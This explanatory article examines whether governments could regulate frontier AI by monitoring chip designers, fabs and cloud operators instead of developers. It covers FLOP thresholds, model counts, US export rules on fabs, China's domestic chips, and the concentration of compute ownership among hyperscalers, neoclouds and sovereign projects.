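# Monitoring compute chokepoints instead of AI developers

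## What does monitoring compute instead of AI developers mean?

Compute is the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models, and nearly all of it comes from specialised chips. Under compute monitoring, a government regulates AI by watching the firms that design, make and rent out these chips. It relies on what those firms can see and on their ability to refuse supply. The more familiar approach, developer oversight, applies rules and inspections directly to the companies that train the models. Supporters of compute monitoring argue that it could replace much of the inspection of developers, because there are few chip and cloud firms, while the number of developers is growing.

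A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input into an output. In training, the developer sets these numbers by running huge amounts of text, images or other data through the network, while the chips adjust the parameters a little at each step to improve the output. In inference, the finished model computes an answer to a user's question. A training run takes far more compute than a single answer, but Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that inference takes up most AI compute overall because users ask so many questions.

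Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating point operations, each of which is one arithmetic step such as a multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP in its training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* equates 10^27 FLOP with a standard laptop running for 30 million years, so 10^25 FLOP would take the same laptop about 300,000 years. The EU has made 10^25 FLOP a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a legal duty applies. *Beyond Training* (2026) records that the United States set a reporting threshold ten times higher in an executive order that it has since revoked.

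### From the chip designer to the developer

An Nvidia H100 is a typical AI chip of recent years. Nvidia designs it and sends the design to a fab, a factory that makes chips to other companies' plans. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML knows how to build. The finished chip goes into a server with seven others, and the server draws about 10 kilowatts. A cloud operator (a firm that runs data centres and gives customers access to the chips in them) buys thousands of these servers and connects them with a very fast network so that they can all work on one job. Sastry and colleagues describe an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s that would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling.

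The developer comes last. It usually rents the machines over the internet, though a company like Google has both the AI team and the data centres. It loads its data and starts a training run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. The run produces a file of parameters, which takes far less hardware to use, perhaps a few dozen chips for one copy of the model. Someone who steals or downloads the file can therefore run it where no regulator would think to look. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on the use of finished models will not be enough for the worst risks, and that regulators also need to oversee training, when the activity is still big enough to find.

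### How many frontier developers there are

*To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, March 2024) counted three or four existing systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP: OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra, Anthropic's Claude 3 and the start-up Inflection's Inflection 2. The research organisation Epoch AI has since listed 33, in a table that ends with the models of mid-2025. It names 22 more that it believes fall below the threshold, though it cannot rule out that they exceed it. The 33 models come from twelve developers: those four companies, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Nvidia, the Chinese companies ByteDance, Zhipu and Huawei, and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

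Some of that growth only reflects better counting. Zhipu's GLM-4, for example, came out in January 2024, before Heim and colleagues made their tally. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models on the list. Many of the figures behind the list are guesses, because developers often do not publish their training compute. When they don't, Epoch AI works backwards from a model's test scores. This method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tried it on models whose compute it knew. The most speculative entries in Epoch's wider database could be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction. Outsiders therefore do not really know who has crossed the threshold, which is one reason to want measurements from the data centres.

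Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold in the coming months. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, gave a median forecast of 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026 (90 per cent interval 51 to 119) and 165 by the end of 2028 (103 to 306). They projected that the world's total AI compute would grow about 4.1 times a year, assigned 30 to 40 per cent of it to training models for release, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. When the same method was applied to past years, its intervals contained the true counts for 2020 to 2023.

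These are counts of models, though, and one firm can release several. Kumar and Manning expect more firms at the top, but they assume this in their calculation rather than derive it. They have to choose what share of a year's training compute the largest run takes. If it takes half, at most two developers can work at that scale, and if it takes a twentieth, up to twenty can. They gave smaller shares more weight in future years because newcomers such as xAI and Mistral had recently started competing. So their forecast is good evidence that the number of models above a fixed threshold will grow, but rather weak evidence about the number of companies.

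A fixed threshold also exaggerates the problem, because training compute grows so fast that a model that was exceptionally large last year is ordinary this year. When Kumar and Manning counted only models within a factor of ten of the largest run to date, they got a median of 14 to 16 new models a year, with no upward trend through 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly projects over 200 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030, but only 11 that year near the largest run in the median scenario. The drafters of the EU's code of practice for these models, in a statement among artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, wrote that they had assumed 5 to 15 companies would fall under its strictest part. A regulator could plausibly inspect fifteen companies. The claim that there are now too many developers to watch is much stronger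 for a government that worries about every model above 10^25 FLOP than for one that worries only about the leading developers.

### Why compute and not data, algorithms or people

An AI developer needs chips, data, algorithms (the methods by which the network learns) and skilled staff. Sastry and colleagues single out compute because of four properties.

Compute is detectable because a large training cluster sits in a data centre that can cover several football fields, draws as much power as tens of thousands of homes and needs permits before construction. Satellites can find most of these buildings, but they cannot show which model is on the machines or whether the machines do AI work at all.

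Computing power is excludable, which means that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Two users also cannot use the same computing power at the same time. In contrast, anyone who has a published idea can copy it for free, which is why the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. A cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second at full speed would need a million seconds, or a little under twelve days, to reach 10^26 FLOP. It would take longer in practice because no cluster runs at full speed. A regulator can therefore use a cluster's size to work out the largest model its owner could have trained by a given date.

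Finally, a few firms dominate the supply at several stages, chip design and manufacture above all. Sastry and colleagues rated each input on all four properties, and added the finished model for comparison:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
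| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are judgements, supported by reasons but not by measurements. Talent, for instance, scores low on quantifiability because citation counts are a poor guide to how good a researcher is, and the authors add that civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may track people. Several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, their own summary of the paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues raise the worry that this tilts the paper towards developers' interests, and they call the suspicion "healthy". The suspicion seems fair here, since a scheme that sends inspectors to developers' suppliers might suit the developers very well.

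In the table, trained models also score high on concentration, presumably because so few organisations could make frontier models in early 2024. If the number of developers keeps growing, that rating will drop and compute's advantage over trained models will increase, but the rating won't drop by much if the real frontier stays at about fifteen models a year.

### The argument in four premises

The case for watching the chips instead of the developers needs four things to be true:

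1. Frontier AI needs large amounts of specialised chips.
2. Those chips pass through few hands.
3. The firms that handle the chips can see how customers use them, or can refuse the use.
4. What those firms see is what a regulator needs to know.

The case for monitoring compute fails wherever any one of these conditions fails. If a developer could reach a dangerous capability with a few hundred chips, even a perfect register of large clusters would miss that developer. If a state designs and makes its own chips and runs them in its own data centres, no outside firm can report anything. A cloud operator might know that a customer has rented ten thousand chips for three months, but not what for. Or it might know that the customer trained a very large language model, but not whether the model can help someone make a pathogen, which is what the regulator wanted to know. Most real failures will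 be partial, so the argument will still hold for some developers but not for others.

The need for chips has been documented the longest. Over thirteen years, the compute used in leading training runs grew by a factor of 350 million, doubling about every six months. Developers paid for this growth because of scaling laws, the finding that a model's error on its training task falls predictably as compute rises. The spending has continued. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

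More capable models don't always take more compute. GPT-5 used less than its predecessor in pretraining, the long first stage of training on bulk data, according to Epoch estimates reported by Transformer. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can, used less than 10^23 FLOP, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 used. Better methods also keep lowering the compute that any given ability requires. Heim and colleagues answer that the most capable models will still come from a small number of compute-rich developers for as long as scaling up keeps improving models. That answer works if the danger lies in being ahead of everyone else, but a fixed ability, such as designing a virus, will sooner or later require less compute than any threshold a regulator can monitor.

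The last premise, that the firms see what a regulator needs, looks even weaker when a developer is very large. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that one million would be enough for a laboratory to carry out dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. OpenAI uses the same fleet for research, training and serving about a billion users. Calculating the most that a cluster could train is useful for modest clusters, but it helps little here because the maximum is far above any threshold. Monitoring all large-scale compute would also mean monitoring a lot of compute that the best-known developers don't use. OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, on Epoch AI's estimate, and the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

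### Three aims that need different information

People want compute monitoring for different reasons, and they often borrow an argument that works for one purpose to support another.

One aim of monitoring compute is to keep chips from a rival state. In October 2022 the United States banned selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI. To enforce a rule like that, officials need to know where the chips are and who has them, but not what anyone is training.

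A different aim is to find dangerous training runs. The customer may hold or rent the chips legally, so the concern is how they are used. Officials need to know who the customer is and how large the run is, preferably before it ends. Know-your-customer rules, which require a firm to establish who is buying its service and why, mainly serve this aim, but they overlap with export controls. Policy researchers had proposed such rules for cloud operators to close a gap in the chip export controls. The 2023 US executive order then adopted them for foreign customers, alongside its reporting rules for large training runs. Kumar and Manning note that the Biden administration's last export framework, in turn, used a training-compute threshold to decide which models to control.

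The remaining aim is to check that developers behave safely, which includes testing a model before using it, acting on bad test results, and protecting the parameters from theft. Chip counts and rental records can't show whether a developer has done any of this. Sastry and colleagues warn that severe risks could arise even from models a company uses only internally. The 2023 order required developers to give the government their safety-test results, and Sastry and colleagues propose reports from both developers and cloud operators, backed by outside auditors. They call compute governance one tool among several, so using it instead of developer oversight would go further than they propose.

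## How few are the chip designers and fabs?

The AI chip supply chain is most concentrated in manufacturing. One company builds the essential lithography machines, another makes most of the processors, and three make nearly all of the memory. Chip design is becoming less concentrated because Google, Amazon and other big users of AI chips now design their own. China is also building a separate supply chain, which is small by world standards but already makes enough chips to train very large models.

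### Machines, fabs, memory and packaging

Lithography machines print a chip's circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer with light. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which the finest patterns require. A fab without EUV machines can expose the same layer several times with older deep ultraviolet machines. This produces finer patterns than a single exposure, though not the finest, and it is slower and spoils more chips.

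Outside China, only Samsung and Intel compete with TSMC near the leading edge at significant scale. A processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory.

Packaging then joins the processor and the memory into one component. Many companies package ordinary chips, and a US government list of trusted packaging and testing firms began with 24 names. Far fewer can do the advanced packaging that AI chips need, and TSMC does most of that itself.

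It is hard to enter any of these businesses. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, ranks chipmaking among the most complex industrial processes ever developed and notes that new manufacturing processes have taken decades to mature. He considers a cheaper method that does without giant fabs possible but unlikely in the near term. China's largest fab company, SMIC, has shown that a determined state can get part of the way sooner, since it makes 7-nanometre chips on the older lithography machines. (The nanometre figure is a label for a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers are more advanced.)

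### More designers, the same fab

Nvidia still leads in chip design, but it has company. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* compares five designers by the computing power they shipped in the last quarter of 2025. It converts each chip's peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic into a number of Nvidia H100s. The shares below Nvidia's follow from its figures:

| Designer | Shipped, in H100 equivalents | Share of the five | Main fab |
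|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% | TSMC |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% | TSMC |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% | TSMC |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% | TSMC |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% | SMIC |

TSMC's customers therefore shipped about 97 per cent of this computing power. The true figure is somewhat lower because the ranking leaves out smaller designers, several of them Chinese. All such figures are estimates because designers rarely publish exact sales. Epoch AI, which keeps a database of chip sales, estimates Nvidia's and AMD's sales from their revenue.

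Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) puts Nvidia's market share at about 70 per cent but forecasts that it will shrink as Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI invest in their own chip designs. It cites a projection that servers with custom chips will make up 27.8 per cent of AI server shipments in 2026. Shipments of custom chips would grow by 44.6 per cent over the year, against 16.1 per cent for the graphics processors that companies like Nvidia sell to anyone. Many of the companies designing custom chips hire Broadcom to help turn their plans into a chip that a fab can make. TSMC makes the chips for all five, so their move into chip design increases the number of designers but not the number of fabs.

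Custom chips do remove one outside source of records. When Nvidia sells chips to Microsoft, both companies have records of them, which an official could compare. Google has mostly kept its chips, called TPUs, for its own data centres. It designs, owns and runs them and trains models on them, so only Broadcom, the fab and the other manufacturers can confirm from outside how many exist. This is a large exception, because Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly thanks to its TPUs. Epoch AI's account of who owns the world's AI chips mentions a plan for Broadcom to sell TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic, and those sales may narrow the gap in outside records a little.

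A regulator that relied on chip designers would have gone from dealing with one dominant firm to half a dozen, some of which are also the developers it wants to watch. Relying on fabs instead, it would still deal mainly with TSMC.

### The Huawei order and the duties on fabs

US rules have barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since 2020. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die (the piece of silicon that carries the circuit) made by TSMC. It matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied doing any business with Huawei. TSMC had apparently made the dies without knowing where they would end up.

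Three months later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, imposed new requirements on fabs and packaging firms. In its explanation of the rule, BIS (2025) does not name Sophgo, but it describes this kind of evasion, in which customers misstate what their chips can do and buy through intermediaries or shell companies.

Until then, BIS had told fabs to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS now conceded that a chip with fewer transistors could still exceed the legal performance limit. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into something more powerful. The fab might not be able to check, because its contract could forbid it to analyse the customer's design file, and a chip's performance is hard to work out even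 from the file.

The new rule starts from facts that a fab can establish for itself. If a logic chip (a processor, as opposed to memory) comes from a 16- or 14-nanometre process or anything more advanced, the fab or packaging firm must presume that it is a controlled data-centre chip. As first written, the rule gave three ways to overcome the presumption:

1. The designer is on a list of approved companies or counts as an authorised one. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) adds that the designer must attest that the chip falls below the performance limit.
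2. The fab packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.
3. An approved packaging firm does the packaging and makes the same attestation.

A fab can estimate the transistor count without seeing the design, because BIS defines the count as the density of the manufacturing process multiplied by the area of the die. For example, if a process fits 100 million transistors into a square millimetre, a product with 300 square millimetres of silicon reaches 30 billion.

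BIS put 33 companies on its first list of approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Broadcom. Authorised status was a temporary alternative for designers with headquarters in Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the United States, if they had no parent company in an arms-embargoed country and agreed to let the fab report on them. From April 2026, designers would have had to apply for approval and could then have stayed authorised for only 180 days, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed this change to 31 December 2026.

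For each authorised designer, the fab sends BIS a quarterly report with the designer's name and address, the products it bought and the quantities. The fab also fills in a know-your-customer form, which asks, among other things, whether a freight forwarder is the final destination and whether anyone seems to be paying too much. If the fab cannot explain a suspicious answer, it has to investigate further before going ahead with the order.

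### The changes of November 2026

Some Chinese designers used an opening left by the transistor counts. *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites a source who said some Chinese designers of AI chips still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November 2026. Reuters could not verify the arrangements under which TSMC made those chips. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers* cites Financial Times reporting that designers could go through independent packaging and testing firms, which could certify that a design fell outside the controls.

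A BIS rule that took effect that day closes the opening. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), fabs and packaging firms can no longer overcome the presumption by counting transistors if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries. These include Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the US government considers likely transit points for chips going to China. The designer generally has to be approved or authorised. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips in the controlled category, whatever their destination, if the designer is not approved or authorised.

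The test therefore now looks at who designed the chip rather than what the chip is. This is easier to apply, and the approved list includes no company from mainland China, so Sophgo would need a licence for the same order today. But the new test depends more on knowing who is behind a customer, which TSMC failed to establish before. The obvious way to evade it is to order through a front company in a friendly country. TSMC has told staff and customers to check parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes more closely, including for orders that come through intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-East Asia.

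The rule also covers much more than AI chips. Phones, televisions and cars have used 16- and 14-nanometre chips for about a decade. TSMC has reportedly also paused shipments to non-Chinese designers while it checks their compliance. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) attributes this to Nikkei Asia, and TSMC has not confirmed it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns of immediate disruption for Israeli designers, who cannot become authorised because of where they are based and already need approval. An industry insider told the Financial Times that Washington would probably license ordinary phone chips, but that the process could delay production considerably. Because there are so few fabs, one government's rules, including mistaken ones, can affect nearly every chip designer in the world.

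### Counting chips as they leave the fab

These duties exist to stop particular sales, but the same information could support a register of all new AI chips. The fab knows which design it is making, for whom, on how many wafers and with how many working dies. The packaging firm knows how many dies went into finished products and whether it added high-bandwidth memory. These figures could be checked against memory makers' records, since each design uses a fixed number of memory stacks. A large order for memory without a matching order for processors would need an explanation. If each finished chip got a serial number, the designer could record who bought it.

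Barnett makes such tracking part of a plan for limiting AI development by international agreement. Governments would ban training above a compute threshold, move all large clusters into monitored data centres and make sure that new chips went only there. He thinks tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding those already sold. New chips come from a handful of known facilities. Chips already sold may have passed through several owners, and smuggled chips may have no formal record. Some may be in military data centres that a state won't open to inspectors. Governments that expect a ban might also stockpile chips.

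Barnett gives no numbers for this judgement, but the growth of production supports it. The world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The five designers in Voronoi's ranking shipped about 4.5 million in a single quarter. At that pace, chips made after a register began would match the existing stock within about ten months. The older chips would still matter, because Barnett worries about the absolute number of untracked chips rather than their share of the total, and a few per cent of 15 million is enough for a serious training run.

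The United States has no such register, and the reports that fabs send to BIS would not provide one, because they cover authorised designers but not approved ones. Nvidia, Google's parent Alphabet, AMD and Amazon are all approved, so the reports omit the companies behind about 97 per cent of the computing power in Voronoi's ranking. This exemption makes sense for BIS, which wanted to catch unknown customers and had already vetted the big ones. A government that wanted to know how much AI compute exists would have to start with the biggest designers instead.

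BIS chose fabs for the reporting duty because so few can make these chips, which limited the paperwork to a few firms. That part of the argument for compute monitoring has held up in practice. But even a perfect count at the fab doesn't show where the chips go after they leave, so tracking them further requires records from the firms that sell the chips and the firms that run them.

### China's own chips

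Chinese companies now supply much of their home market. The research firm IDC put Huawei's share of China's AI chip market at 28 per cent in the first half of 2026 and Nvidia's at 34 per cent, according to Reuters. Other companies had the remaining 38 per cent.

Some Chinese-designed chips are made in foreign fabs. Some Chinese designers used TSMC, and Samsung's Chinese customers include ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Kunlun, the AI chip unit of the search company Baidu. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists foreign fabs as one of three ways Chinese companies could get advanced computing power before November, along with renting it abroad and diverting chips through third countries. Only the chips that SMIC and other Chinese fabs make are out of reach of a US-led scheme from the start. An official could count the chips Nvidia sells to China at TSMC and at the point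 of sale, and would lose sight of them only afterwards.

Huawei's 132,000 H100 equivalents were about 3 per cent of what the five designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025. This is a fair first estimate of the share of new compute beyond US-led monitoring, but it omits Huawei's Chinese competitors. If every company in IDC's remaining 38 per cent were Chinese, used Chinese fabs and delivered as much computing power relative to its market share as Huawei, the total would be 6 or 7 per cent. That is probably too high, given the orders at TSMC and Samsung, and it combines figures from different periods, so a range of 3 to 7 per cent seems reasonable. Practically all of this compute stays in China for now. Epoch AI assigns every Huawei AI chip to Chinese customers because it has found no evidence of significant sales elsewhere.

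That three per cent is one quarter's output from one company. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision often used in training. Chips equal to 132,000 H100s, running in one cluster at a third of full speed, would reach 10^26 FLOP in about a month, which is ten times the EU's threshold. China's small share of the world's AI compute production matters a great deal if the aim is to slow a rival state, but much less if the aim is to find every dangerous training run, because that share is already enough for one.

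Huawei's individual chips remain well behind Nvidia's. In September 2025 Huawei announced that its Ascend 950PR, planned for 2026, would perform 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8-bit precision. US export controls measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. The Ascend 950PR therefore has a TPP of 8,000. National Law Review lists 15,832 for Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, 36,000 for the newer B200 and 54,000 for the B300. Huawei makes up some of the difference by wiring more chips together, which uses more electricity and more of SMIC's limited capacity.

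Lithography and memory limit how fast this supply chain can grow. SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, and the January 2025 rule also restricted parts and software that make the older machines more precise. The United States put controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024 and widened its definition of advanced memory chips in January, after finding that the old one did not cover some of the production it was meant to. The Financial Times reported in November 2026 that China's technology companies faced rising memory prices and a shortage of capacity at SMIC and other domestic suppliers.

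The November rule will make those shortages worse at first, since designers who lose access to TSMC will compete with Huawei for capacity at SMIC. TSMC now generally limits the affected Chinese customers to 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging, whereas most leading AI chips use 7 nanometres or less. But TSMC used to check the computing power of some Chinese designs before it made them, so it knew what those chips could do and how many there were. If the same designers move to SMIC, they will probably get fewer and slower chips, and no company outside China will be able to count them.

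## How few are the large cloud operators?

AI chips must be installed in data centres before developers can use them, and few companies do this on a large scale. At the end of 2025, three companies owned about half of the world's AI compute, and about a dozen owned 80 per cent. But most of the biggest owners also train their own AI models, which means much of frontier AI development involves no outside compute provider.

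### Half, 80 per cent and 95 per cent

The industry calls the largest general cloud operators hyperscalers. In the United States the term usually covers Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, although Meta has no cloud business. Epoch AI estimates that these five owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. So ownership became more concentrated while the number of large models grew.

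Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 25 per cent and that of all Chinese companies together at just over 5 per cent. The other shares below follow from Epoch AI's estimates for single companies and from its figure for the world total, about 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025. (That is higher than the 15 million it gave in January, and some of those chips were still waiting to be installed.)

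| Owner | Share of world AI compute, end of 2025 | Rents to others? | Trains large models itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together | 36% | Yes | Microsoft and Amazon |
| Meta | 10% | No | Yes |
| CoreWeave | 4% | Yes | No |
| xAI | 3% | From 2026 | Yes |
| Chinese companies | 5% | Some | Some |
| Everyone else | 17% | Mostly | Unknown |

Three owners, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, are enough to cover half the total. If Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle were all the same size, Google and any two of them would have 49 per cent, but Microsoft and Amazon are almost certainly bigger than Oracle.

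The seven companies named in the table together account for 78 per cent. Reaching 80 per cent would take another 400,000 H100 equivalents, which have to come from much smaller firms. Tesla has disclosed 120,000. CoreWeave, the largest of the newer AI clouds, cites an outside estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 such companies in the United States and Europe combined, which would leave those 15 with fewer than 57,000 each on average. On these figures, a regulator would need to watch about a dozen owners, or a few more if CoreWeave overstates its size.

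Chinese companies own slightly more than 5 per cent of the total, so no list of operators outside China can reach 95 per cent. To come close, a regulator would have to find everyone in the last row of the table, and nobody has published a full breakdown of that group. Epoch AI's *FAQ* mentions "at least dozens more" small clouds, companies that buy chips for their own use, and national laboratories. Some of the chips in that row have been smuggled into China.

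The shares are approximate because hyperscalers don't publish how many chips they buy. Epoch AI instead works from analysts' estimates, capital spending and Nvidia's remarks about its biggest customers. H100 equivalents are also only a loose guide to how chips perform in practice. The concentration may have peaked. Nvidia reported that in the quarter ending January 2026 the five hyperscalers made up slightly over half of its data-centre revenue, and that its other customers led the growth.

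A dozen owners is a manageable number, but it is about as many as the 5 to 15 leading developers that the drafters of the EU's code of practice expected, and several companies are in both groups. Monitoring the owners saves a government a lot of work only if it also cares about the many smaller developers, most of whom have to rent computing power.

### CoreWeave and the other neoclouds

A neocloud is a newer cloud operator that mainly rents out AI chips. Activant Capital's *Neoclouds and the New Economics of AI Compute* (2026) traces the boom in these companies to 2023, when the hyperscalers could not add AI chips as fast as customers wanted them. By late that year, a large share of Microsoft's newest chips was going to a single customer, OpenAI, and smaller companies had to look elsewhere.

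CoreWeave grew fastest, from 17,000 chips and 10 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2022 to 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts at the end of 2024. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership estimates puts the company at about 520,000 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 852,000 H100s. CoreWeave had 850 megawatts of capacity in use by then and expects to reach about 1.7 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

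Neoclouds pay 5 to 10 per cent more for Nvidia servers than hyperscalers do. A chip costs $30,000 to $40,000 or more, so a large stock of idle chips would tie up billions of dollars. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave now buys most of its chips only weeks before it can plug them in. *Neoclouds*, a newsletter article by measuredai, reports that CoreWeave had 49 data centres in March 2026 and leased essentially all of them. It also had $99.4 billion of contracted revenue still to deliver. According to the same article, former bitcoin miners are the landlords of much of the sector, and Nvidia and Google guarantee the rent. I/O Fund, an investment site, adds that CoreWeave and Nebius have fast-growing debts and that Nvidia invests in such companies and backs them financially.

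Companies that rent computing capacity are often bigger than the companies they rent it from. CoreWeave rents to OpenAI, Meta and, since April 2026, Anthropic. Microsoft also rents from neoclouds and passes some of that capacity on to its own customers. At Sines in Portugal, for example, the data-centre company Start Campus provides the site, the neocloud Nscale owns the chips, and Microsoft uses them. If Microsoft rented the chips out to an AI developer, that developer would be three contracts away from the company that controls the building. Regulators who required "the cloud provider" to report large training runs would have to specify which of these firms they meant.

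Nebius, Nscale and Lambda are the other well-known neoclouds, and none appears close to CoreWeave in size. If CoreWeave's claim about its next 15 rivals is right, the three together had less than 852,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. But Nscale could grow quickly. Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that the Sines site had 32,000 H100 equivalents and projected 470,000 by September 2027.

### Does relying on Nvidia make neoclouds easier to monitor?

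Nvidia's records could probably be used to count most of the chips that neoclouds own, because neoclouds have to buy from Nvidia. Google, by contrast, can design a new TPU with Broadcom's help and install it in a Google building. A supplier that has also invested in a customer or guaranteed its leases should know a good deal about that customer's plans. If Nvidia stopped selling to a neocloud, the company would have almost no other source of chips for its next data centre, though the chips it already had would keep working.

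Debt and stock-market listings also make a company's computing capacity easier to estimate. CoreWeave, which is indebted and leases its buildings, published its chip count in the documents for its share sale and has reported its power capacity every quarter since. Epoch AI can therefore estimate its fleet at between 811,000 and 866,000 H100 equivalents, with 90 per cent confidence. Google is one of the richest companies in the world, but its compute is harder to estimate. The corresponding range for compute use at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, is 1 million to 2.5 million.

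The chips are hard to trace because Nvidia often sells through server makers and distributors, so its first customer may be the firm that assembles the servers rather than the one that will run them. Epoch AI cannot attribute about a quarter of all Nvidia compute to specific owners, and neoclouds may have most of that quarter. Nvidia presumably knows more, but its sales records end at delivery and don't show which developer is renting the chips in a given month. Only the neocloud has that information. A regulator could therefore use Nvidia to find the neoclouds, but would then have to approach each one separately.

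### Sovereign compute

Sovereign compute is AI capacity that a government builds, funds or sponsors to have it under national control. Nvidia made about 15 per cent of its data-centre revenue from such projects in 2025 and named customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain as the main buyers. Nvidia calls the projects "sovereign AI", a term with no clear definition. Governments promote them, but companies own most of them, and many of those companies are neoclouds from outside the United States. Some chips are therefore counted as both sovereign compute and neocloud capacity.

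What matters for monitoring is whose law the operator has to obey. Four large sites outside the United States show the range. Only Stargate UAE is plainly a national project, and the other three are mainly commercial. The figures come from Epoch AI and date from June 2026:

| Site | Owner of the chips | User | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | G42 (Emirati) | OpenAI | 250,000 projected for December 2026, 2 million for 2028 |
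| Sines, Portugal | Nscale (British) | Microsoft | 32,000, with 470,000 projected for 2027 |
| Batam, Indonesia | Oracle (American) | Not listed | 84,000 |
| Nusajaya, Malaysia | Not listed | Not listed | 280,000, with 490,000 projected for October 2026 |

Oracle is an American company, so the US government could order it to keep records in Batam much as it could in Texas, unless Indonesian law forbade it. Stargate UAE would be harder to monitor through its operator, G42, which answers to the government in Abu Dhabi. At 2 million H100 equivalents, the site would be larger than any data centre in the world today. Its user is OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, so for a project like this an American regulator could get records more easily from the developer than from the cloud operator.

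The United States has another source of leverage over the Gulf because it licenses the chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to G42 and the same number to Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. It made both approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements. At roughly 2.5 H100 equivalents per chip, each approval covered about a third of the computing capacity Epoch AI projects for the first phase of Stargate UAE. A project built in stages needs more chips as it grows, and as long as those chips require licences, Washington can attach conditions each time. Its leverage is weaker once the chips are installed, because the main threat left is to withhold the next batch.

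The EU could require record-keeping at its planned AI gigafactories without asking another government, because the operators would be inside the EU and the requirement could be written into the terms of their public funding. In 2025 the European Commission described the gigafactories as sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each, built jointly by companies and public bodies. A regulator in Washington would still depend on Europeans to share what they found.

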